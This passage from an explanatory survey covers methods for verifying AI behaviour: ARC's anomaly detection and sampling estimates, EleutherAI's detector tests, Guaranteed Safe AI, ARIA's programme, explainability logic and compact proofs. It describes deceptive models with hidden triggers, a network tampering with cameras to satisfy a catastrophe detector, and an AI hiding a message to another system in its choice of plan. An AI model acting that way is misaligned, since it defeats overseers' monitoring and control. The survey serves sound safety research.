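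Filan also pointed out that, described abstractly enough, an AI that waits for a chance to take over is always doing the same thing. A detailed explanation will reveal the change on day 50, but also many changes that don't matter. A coarse explanation avoids those false alarms but may miss the takeover. ARC has no settled way to choose the level of detail.

False alarms are less of a problem if people can examine the flagged cases. ARC suggests that developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm. It concedes that this would not work if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody could tell whether the flagged action was harmful.

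Another objection is that ARC's explanation is about the model, not the vault. Suppose a thief steals the diamond with a technique the model doesn't represent, and the camera images stay the same. The model predicts that nobody will touch the diamond, and therefore that it will look safe. This is the usual reason for that prediction, so the alarm doesn't go off. The limit follows from ARC's aim of eliciting information the model has, because no explanation of the model can reveal a theft the model didn't represent.

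More troublingly, the model might represent the theft in terms so alien that the explanation from training also covers it. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has replied that researchers would flag the theft if even one permitted reduced explanation failed to cover it, so it would go unnoticed only if it were inseparable, inside the model, from whatever normally keeps the diamond in view. He doubted that this could happen and asked critics for a concrete example. But neither side can settle the question without an exact definition of an explanation.

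### Detecting a second way of answering

Researchers can test part of this idea without a full theory of explanation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to give their best answer if the prompt named Alice and to use a rule that was only sometimes right if it named Bob. In the first version, detectors distinguished the Bob prompts from the Alice prompts with an average AUC of 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but they could have done this just by detecting the name.

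Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, made the task harder. They used 16 names to signal normal answers and 16 to signal the unreliable rule. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the normal names, then tested them on hard questions with the other 12 normal names and 12 of the names for the unreliable rule. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, geography and science. The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small by current standards.

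Most of the detectors measured how far the model's activations on a new question were from those on the trusted questions. The best detector that had seen only trusted questions averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that also used the unlabelled test questions as a group reached 0.94 and 0.79. Scores varied widely between subjects. Here are some results averaged over the detectors.

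| Questions about | AUC on Mistral 7B | AUC on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Three of the four scores in the last two rows are close to chance. On a few other subjects, Llama had never properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and for positive and negative texts, but the detectors still failed. The population questions were accidentally flawed, because "true" was nearly always the right answer to the easy ones and hardly ever to the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that the method may suit low-stakes uses but needs improvement before high-stakes use.

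They also tried a probe modelled on MacDiarmid and colleagues', which had detected the hidden trigger in vulnerable-code models almost perfectly. Their version was designed to detect common misconceptions instead of deception, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, which suggests that a detector that works on one kind of bad behaviour may fail on another.

These poor results for simple detectors don't refute ARC's proposal, because none of the detectors used the kind of explanation ARC wants. Neyman had given two reasons to expect trouble from looking for unusual activations. First, the method treats all directions of change as equally important, although some affect the output far more than others. Second, the important difference might lie in a combination of activations that a simple distance does not capture. He proposed searching only among features that causally explain the model's good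 performance.

Johnston and colleagues report one result that fits his view. They also built detectors that estimated how much each internal part contributed to the answer. These did worse overall, but when Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one of them scored 0.96, while a detector that applied the same scoring rule to raw activations scored 0.51.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling

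Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on the more basic question of whether an explanation can predict a network's behaviour at least as well as tests do. A tester can estimate a network's average output over many possible inputs by running it on a random sample of them. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that for every type of network there is an algorithm that makes an estimate at least as accurate in about the same time, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network itself. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined exactly. Roughly, it must work out its estimate from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

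Suppose a program takes 20 bits of input, which gives about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument from its structure puts its average output at 0. Someone runs it on 100 random inputs and gets 1 every time. A tester would estimate the average as 1. By ARC's rule, a mechanistic algorithm with no further explanation should answer 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, because the runs change its estimate only for those 100 inputs and leave the rest at 0. If the program always returns 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and an algorithm given that explanation can estimate the average as 1. This is an unusually strict form of the evidential claim, since a clean test record counts for almost nothing on its own.

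ARC cares about this because sampling is a very slow way to measure the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10^18. A tester would need about 10^18 samples to see one, but only about 3 million to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. The failures of Knight and Leveson's programs were not, so an algorithm that assumes independence needs a way to detect when that assumption is wrong.

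The first substantial result came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its algorithm starts with statistics of the random inputs, such as their averages, their spread and how they vary together, and calculates from the weights what these become after each layer, without running any input through the network. For greater accuracy, it tracks more complicated statistics called higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

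If the network has n units in each layer, one run takes about n² operations per layer. Reaching a typical error of ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs, and so about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations, fewer by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, provided the target error is small enough. In experiments on networks with a more common activation function, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the algorithm was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

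But these networks had random weights and had learned nothing. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be covered. Training creates the structures that make a network useful and possibly dangerous. In 2025 ARC reported only partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, and it did not expect the same algorithm to work on them. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Nobody has yet shown that ARC's methods could find such a trigger in a large language model.

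Complete success at estimation would not by itself solve the vault problem. ARC plans to estimate how often a "catastrophe detector" would classify a network's outputs as catastrophic, and then to train the network until the estimate is very low. If the detector judges by the cameras, a network could satisfy it by tampering with them. ARC recognises this weakness, and mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to help with it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that work is now "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. A regulator who wanted to require good outcomes "for the usual reason" would therefore have no definition to enforce.

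Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that ARC's plan rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a trained network is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems far beyond human ability make its work obsolete.

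## Guaranteed safe AI and specifications about the world

ARC's methods need an explanation of the trained network, and nobody can yet produce one for a large model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes proving something about the network's effects on the world instead. It is the most fully developed of the proposals that don't require explaining the AI.

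### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Given the current state of the world and an action, it returns the possible outcomes, with probabilities where there are good grounds for them. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a policy (a rule for choosing actions from past observations) a number between 0 and 1 in a given world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates this number or a bound on it. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is within limits that, ideally, the public has helped to set.

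Engineers need a world model to prove things about outcomes, such as that the water never gets hot enough to scald anyone. Without one, they could only prove things about inputs and outputs, such as that a controller never requests more than 60 degrees. The definition treats the policy as a function from observations to actions and leaves out the calculations in between. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore hold that a guarantee is possible "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

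The strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose engineers prove that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

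### A controller whose actions are checked first

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework that does not represent the views of all its co-authors, describes one way to build such a system. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each action. Before the action is taken, a checker determines whether a simple baseline controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If it could not, the baseline controller takes over at once.

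Suppose a network decides every minute whether to heat a tank of water, which must never exceed 60 degrees. According to the world model, the water warms by at most 3 degrees during a minute of heating. When the heater goes off, leftover heat warms the water by at most 1 more degree, and then the water cools. The baseline controller keeps the heater off.

| Temperature now | Highest after a minute of heating | Highest if the baseline then takes over | Checker's decision |
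|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | 54 | allow heating |
| 56 | 59 | 60 | allow heating |
| 57 | 60 | 61 | switch the heater off |

If the tank starts cold, it never exceeds 60 degrees, whatever the network proposes, even if the network has an exception like Program B's. The checker looks only two minutes ahead, but the guarantee lasts as long as the world model is right, because every permitted action leaves the baseline able to take over.

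This is a guard like the ones aviation engineers use, with its assumptions written out. One assumption is that the element warms the water by 3 degrees a minute. If someone fits a stronger element that warms it by 5 degrees a minute, the checker will still allow heating at 56, and the water can reach 61. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on the original heating rate.

### Who has to understand what

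Somebody therefore has to know enough about tanks to tell whether the world model is right. An explanation is still required, but of the network's surroundings rather than the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and say that people should ideally be able to read and understand the world model. They grade world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator that nobody can read is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4.

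A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, and people need to understand only that program, not the proof itself, which may be enormous.

The move is worthwhile if the AI's surroundings are easier to understand than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues cite chess, whose rules are much simpler than any policy for playing it well. They also mention that one could instead extract a readable policy from the network and prove guarantees about it directly, and say that only experience can show which approach is easier in a given field. Chess is a favourable case, though, because people invented the rules and can write them all down.

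Most environments also contain people. A model that predicted human behaviour accurately would be an artificial general intelligence, and probably no easier to understand than the system it was meant to check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model instead list everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and that the verifier check every possibility. This keeps the model understandable, but a household robot that has to allow for every possible human movement might hardly be able to move.

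### Levels of specification

The framework also grades specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judge the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
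| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks connect some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |

The rule for the tank is at level 3. At level 4, a car might have to obey the formal rule "never hit a pedestrian" while a neural network determines what counts as a pedestrian. The specification then includes an unexplained network, and someone has to show that the network counts the same things as pedestrians that we do, much as the owner of the vault had to find the diamond in the model's ontology.

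A general rule against harm would need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. Each outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default score for what a person could normally expect. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome that scores below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one.

Suppose the default for a patient is 0.6. If a program prescribes a drug that leaves the patient at 0.4, and the patient would have been at 0.6 without it, the program has done harm. It has not done harm if every alternative would have left the patient at 0.3. It has also done no harm if the drug leaves the patient at 0.7, even if another drug would have achieved 0.9, because 0.7 is above the default. But if the default were 0.8, this last case would count as harm. Whether a program has done harm therefore depends heavily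 on who sets the default, and no proof can show that they chose well.

A chatbot is harder still, because whether its advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the user and the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues say is difficult for a black-box model. Developers who choose this specification may therefore still need to explain the network.

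### The critics and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that any guarantee will apply to a simplified model of the world, not the world itself. Engineers could guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop its computer. He adds that predicting physical events would require very detailed data about initial conditions.

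*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The water warms by at most 3 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature a minute from now. Similarly, researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. This test errs on the side of caution, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

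The same reply cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in a simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs and was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This example is weaker evidence because nobody had proved a bound on how far the simulation could be from reality. A player can win a match despite misjudging some balls, but a safety guarantee requires such a bound.

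Defenders also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to the baseline if they differ. The monitor detects the error in time if the tank's new heating element warms the water from 30 to 35 degrees in a minute, but too late if it warms the water from 56 to 61.

Dalrymple and colleagues give another argument that good world models are possible. An AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This may well be true, but the AI might be the only one with the model, in a form that people can't read.

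Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty. The framework's defenders reply that engineers can list the states a particular system must avoid, or require only that the baseline can always recover, without defining safety in general. The recovery requirement works if there is a safe state to return to. A heater can switch off, and a car needs a backup that can bring it to a stop. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI that runs a company.

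The defenders accept limits on where the framework applies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as managing power grids and supply chains. The paper does not recommend it for building safe chatbots, since natural language is too open a domain, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes much of what people now use AI for.

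Dickson also doubts that the method can scale far enough, and expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. The tank example shows that short checks can add up to a lasting guarantee, provided that a baseline exists. His other objection is harder to answer. He argues that AI may help with proofs, but that most of the difficulty is in writing the model and the specification. The defenders point out that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year, but this is progress on proofs, where Dickson already accepts that AI may help. For models and specifications, they expect AI assistants to suggest drafts and find counterexamples while people keep the final say.

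A clever AI could also hide something in an output that passes every check. If 1,024 plans all satisfy the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, perhaps as part of a message to another system. The defenders suggest also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice can carry only one bit. This limits the AI without requiring anyone to find out what it intends. But many practical problems have more than one good solution, and in those cases engineers could limit how much information the choice can carry.

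### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The first plan, from 2024, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one project from that period, in which Oxford engineers set out to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted such AI because it lacked safety guarantees.

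Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirmed in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that work would go to tools for writing and checking formal models. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

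ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates first on cybersecurity. Its web page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the work. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks.

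This aim is narrower than certifying everything an AI does. The AI writes a program and a proof, and a small, trusted checker confirms the proof. Nobody has to explain the AI that wrote them. Program B could never pass, because a proof of the 60-degree rule has to cover every request, including 734,512. But people still have to decide whether the rule is the right one. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs, and part of the programme aims to help people audit those specifications and assumptions.

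Dalrymple has become less hopeful about the larger aim. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the Guardian that the science needed to treat advanced AI systems as reliable would probably not arrive in time. He recommended working to control the systems and limit the damage.

### Requiring that an observer learn why

The specifications in this framework mostly concern physical effects, such as hot water. A system also affects what observers learn, so a specification can set requirements for that too. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) defines a formal language for such requirements. It can express the requirement that whenever a certain outcome occurs, a certain person comes to know what caused it.

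Their main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step and the first person to bid wins. If several people make the first bid at the same step, one of them wins at random. Here are two ways in which Bidder 1 could lose.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auction | nobody bids | Bidder 2 bids | Bidders 1 and 3 bid |
| Second auction | Bidder 2 bids | nobody bids | Bidders 1 and 3 bid |

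Finkbeiner and colleagues define a cause by the smallest changes to people's actions that would have changed the outcome. In the first auction, Bidder 1 lost because they bid at neither step 1 nor step 2, when a bid at either step could have won. In the second, only a bid at step 1 could have won.

If the auction is blind, bidders see only their own bids, their own wins and whether the auction is open. Bidder 1 then sees the same thing in both cases, so can't know which explanation is right. In this logic, an observer knows a fact only if it is true in every possible history of the system that would have looked the same to them so far.

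The requirement is

□(ψ → ∃X. K(X causes ψ))

The box means "at every moment", ψ is the outcome that needs explaining, and K means "the observer knows that". So the formula means that whenever ψ happens, there is a particular X that the observer knows to be its cause. If K came before ∃X, the observer would only have to know that the loss had some cause or other, which Bidder 1 knows even in the blind auction.

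The third version of the auction sends everyone a signal when the first bid arrives. Bidder 1 then knows when it would have needed to bid, but not who bid first. Publishing every bid would also satisfy the requirement, but it would destroy the bidders' privacy.

### What the tests found

Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote a program that checks such requirements and tried it on all three versions, with two to five bidders. They tested whether Bidder 1 learns how the loss depended on Bidder 1's own bids, on everyone else's actions, and on all actions together. They also tested whether Bidder 2's bids stay private. These are the results for three or more bidders.

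| Auction | Own bids explained | Others' actions explained | All actions explained | Bidder 2's bids private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no | no | no | yes |
| Public | yes | yes | yes | no |
| With signal | yes | no | no | yes |

No check took longer than about ten seconds. With only two bidders, the signal fails the privacy test, because if Bidder 1 hasn't bid, the signal must mean that Bidder 2 has.

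They also tested rock paper scissors, with players who see only their own move and the result. A player who loses with rock knows that the opponent played paper and that scissors would have won. Some people play with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. A player who loses with rock in this version may have lost to paper or the well, so doesn't know whether scissors or paper would have won. The program correctly found that the ordinary game meets the requirement about a player's own moves and that the game with the well does not.

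In a third game, each player picks a side of a coin, and they all win if the coins match. When more than two people play, a player who sees only one coin and the result can't tell what went wrong. It is enough to add a signal that shows a player when theirs was the only coin that didn't match. Every player then knows whether changing their own choice would have helped, however many people are playing.

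### Single runs and sets of runs

A run is one complete history of what a system does. "The water never exceeds 60 degrees" is a property of single runs, because an inspector can judge each run by itself. The system meets the requirement if every possible run passes.

"Bidder 1 knows why the bid failed" is different because it depends on which other runs would have looked the same to Bidder 1. A round in which paper beats rock is identical in the two versions of rock paper scissors, but only the loser in the ordinary game knows what would have won. In the other version, the possibility of a well keeps the loser from knowing, even when nobody plays it. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement, which applies to a whole set of runs, a hyperproperty.

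A tester can't check such requirements by marking each run as a pass or a fail, because the fault lies in how one run relates to another. Comparing all the runs in a test record wouldn't be enough either, since an unrecorded run might look the same to the observer but have a different cause. A guard that rules out some runs can't break the 60-degree rule, but it can break a privacy rule, as in the auction with a signal when only Bidders 1 and 2 can bid.

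However, a hyperproperty is still a behavioural specification. If two systems have the same possible runs, and observers see the same parts of them, both systems meet the requirement or neither does, regardless of their internal workings. A regulator could therefore require explanations without requiring anyone to inspect a network's internals. The bidders in the auction could themselves be neural networks, because the check covers every bid they could make, regardless of why they make it.

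Explanations of this kind would suit Lucie, who wants to know what she would have had to change to get her mortgage. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the similar example of a job applicant who learns that they asked for too much pay. If the applicant then sees a similar application succeed, they can infer roughly what the other person will earn, which is why the researchers study privacy alongside explanation. But the requirement would not satisfy an engineer who wants to know whether a system is safe. Program B could meet it by displaying each request beside the temperature, which would show a scalded person which request caused the scald but would not prevent it.

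The logic also assumes ideal observers, so Bidder 1 knows every possible run of the auction and draws every conclusion that follows. A real bidder might see the signal and not understand it. The researchers leave it to other studies to determine which explanations people find useful.

Their program needs a complete, finite model of the system, and the largest models in the tests had a few thousand states. An auction is easy to model because its rules are short. If a neural network decided who got the mortgage, someone would first have to prove that such a model covered everything the network could do, and proofs about a network's computation take a lot of work.

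## Small networks whose guarantees can be proved

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an explanation can shorten such proofs. It uses a very easy task, in which a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The specification is purely behavioural, and the right answer is indisputable. The researchers trained 151 small networks that differed only in their random seed and were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which proves a lower bound on a given network's accuracy.

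The simplest strategy is brute force: running the network on every input. There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, inputs, and checking them all takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A computer can do this, and the result is the network's exact accuracy. Nobody has to understand the network, just as an inspector could check Block's table by reading every entry.

But each extra number multiplies the possible inputs by 64. With five numbers there are about a billion, with ten about 10^18, and with twenty about 10^36. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every input of twenty numbers by brute force would take 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

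### How the network finds the largest number

The networks are transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, cut down to a single attention head. An attention head gives each position in the input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of what it reads at those positions. The researchers studied the networks' learned parameters and found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers in the input and copies what it reads to the output. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

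If the input is 5, 17, 40, 38, the 40 gets about twelve times the weight of the 38 and about 92% of the total. The input 39, 39, 40, 39 is much harder. The 40 gets 3.4 times the weight of each 39, but there are three 39s, so the 40 gets only about 53% of the total. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore guess where the network is most likely to fail. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this should matter only when all four numbers are that small, which is true of 2,401 of the possible inputs (about 0.014%).

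### Shortening the proof

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a figure from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the figure is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

The first big reduction in the number of inputs to check comes from the head taking an average. Suppose the input is 12, 31, 50, 20, and the correct answer is 50. The 20 has a special role because the network gives its answer at the last position. The 12 and the 31 can only push the network toward a wrong answer, and the average of their effects can't be worse than the worse of the two. So if the network answers correctly on 12, 12, 50, 20 and 31, 31, 50, 20, along with a few close variants, it must also answer correctly on the original input.

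The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64^3, or 262,144, such combinations, and for each one the program assumes the least favourable order. This takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. The figure is lower than the true accuracy because the program counts an input as a failure if any of its simplified versions fails, even if the network answers the original input correctly.

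The number of combinations doesn't depend on input length. For networks trained on twenty numbers, the same strategy proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

The next shortcut relies on what the network learned. If the largest number is 50, any number up to 45 gets at most about 1/480 of the attention weight that 50 gets, so what the head copies from it hardly matters. The program can therefore replace separate checks of the numbers from 0 to 45 with one check that assumes the most harmful content. It does not certify inputs that contain a number from 46 to 49. With gaps like this, the proof needs only about 2 million operations, but the accuracy it guarantees falls to 70.2%.

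The proven lower bound would fall further without a correction for combinations of values that cannot occur together. Suppose an output is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each part separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, which gives a lower bound of −10. The researchers knew from their explanation that some parts of the network hardly vary with certain inputs, so they could regroup the sums before looking for the worst case.

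| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Small numbers grouped, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Further simplifications of attention and of the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 28.3% |

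### What the trade-off means

Across all the strategies, the proofs that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues point out that a short proof replaces the network with a simplified description and loses detail, so the weaker guarantees may not count against explanations. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the description better. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they think one reason is that they don't understand how the head copies 64 different numbers using only 32 dimensions.

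However, most of the reduction in computation required very little understanding. Going from 140 trillion operations to 34 million depended mainly on the network's design, which its developers knew before training. Knowing how the attention weights vary with the size of a number cut the operations by another factor of 16, but weakened the guarantee by 25 percentage points. So the results support a modest version of the evidential claim. When there are too many inputs to test them all, a guarantee has to rest on some knowledge of the network's structure, but that may be far less than most people would call an explanation.

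Ordinary tests are also better for anyone who only wants to know how accurate the network is. A tester who runs 3,000 random inputs and sees two failures can be 95% confident that the accuracy is above 99.7%. A proof removes the remaining doubt but establishes a much lower accuracy. Its advantage is that it also shows which inputs the network is certain to get right. A developer could let the network answer only those and send the rest to a slower, conventional program. This would be similar to the filter in front of Program B, which let through only the requests that someone had checked.

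### Why small errors become large ones

The head's attention scores come from multiplying four tables of numbers. The researchers could replace the product with a single simple pattern, in which only the size of a number matters, and the error was small. To save more work, they tried simplifying each of the four tables before multiplying. The four errors were small too, but nobody knew how they would combine, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

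Networks with many layers make this worse. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds a new error of 1. After ten layers the total could be as high as 1,023. In practice many errors probably cancel, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone shows why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this. They suggest settling for typical-case estimates, such as the heuristic arguments that the Alignment Research Center studies, instead of worst-case proofs.

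An explanation can account for nearly everything a network does and still guarantee nothing, because a guarantee depends as much on the small part left unexplained as on the rest. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get guarantees from explanations.

### Attempts at larger networks

People had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a follow-up that Gross co-wrote, outlines an automatic procedure. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the original network's activations at many layers using a limited set of features. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. They could prove something useful about a single layer but nothing about the whole model. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's description preserved over 90% of the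 first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

Another approach is to change the network until a proof is possible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started with a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the small task of choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani removed a calculation that is hard to verify, replaced some attention heads with short readable programs, and adjusted the weights that connect those programs to the rest of the network. The part that does the task then had only three connections, and a solver verified it on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

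The more useful result is that the choice of quotation mark stays the same under every small enough change to the final activations, since anyone could run 1,280 prompts directly. But Somani stresses that the guarantee covers the rebuilt circuit and not the original model. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the smallest exact circuit Somani found used all 144 attention heads. The work is therefore better evidence for Rudin's advice to build readable models from the start than for the claim that people can explain the models they already have.

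In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) left GPT-2 unchanged and proved narrower claims about it. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and asked whether each head would keep giving the most weight to the same word if the numbers representing the input changed very slightly. They could prove this on all 60 sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. The same explanation was therefore much more secure for the first head, which nobody could have known from studying single inputs. But the changes were less than 3% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the proofs don't cover any other sentence.

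Rewording a sentence changes the input far more. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested replacement networks, which stand in for part of a language model and break its activity into features with readable labels. In their example, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen have labels about pathogens, but replacing one word with a synonym changes these to labels about workplace culture. An inspector who relied on the labels would approve the reworded request. In one replacement network for GPT-2, changing one word left only eight or nine of the 20 strongest features the same in the worst layer, and a full paraphrase left about two.

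Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the one-word substitutions. Ladner and Althoff also retrained the replacement network to match the model more closely on reworded inputs. The largest error that their verifier could not rule out fell by about 90%, but they could still prove that a feature would survive rewording for only two or three of the top 20. Their verifier can't handle a whole model, so they checked one layer at a time.

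None of this work guarantees how a language model will behave in use. The story-writing model, for which the whole-model proof failed, is about 30,000 times smaller than a network with a trillion weights. Its specification is also looser than "output the largest number", and a chatbot's is looser still.

### Many explanations of one network

Even if researchers solved these problems, a network might not have one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only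 the second is.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that performs the task by itself, and then work out what its units compute. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every interpretation of its units as logical steps, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the units' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

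The second way is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for its steps inside the network. The test is to change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and check whether the outputs still agree. The researchers tried just two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other passed perfectly, with each algorithm passing in at least one place.

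The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

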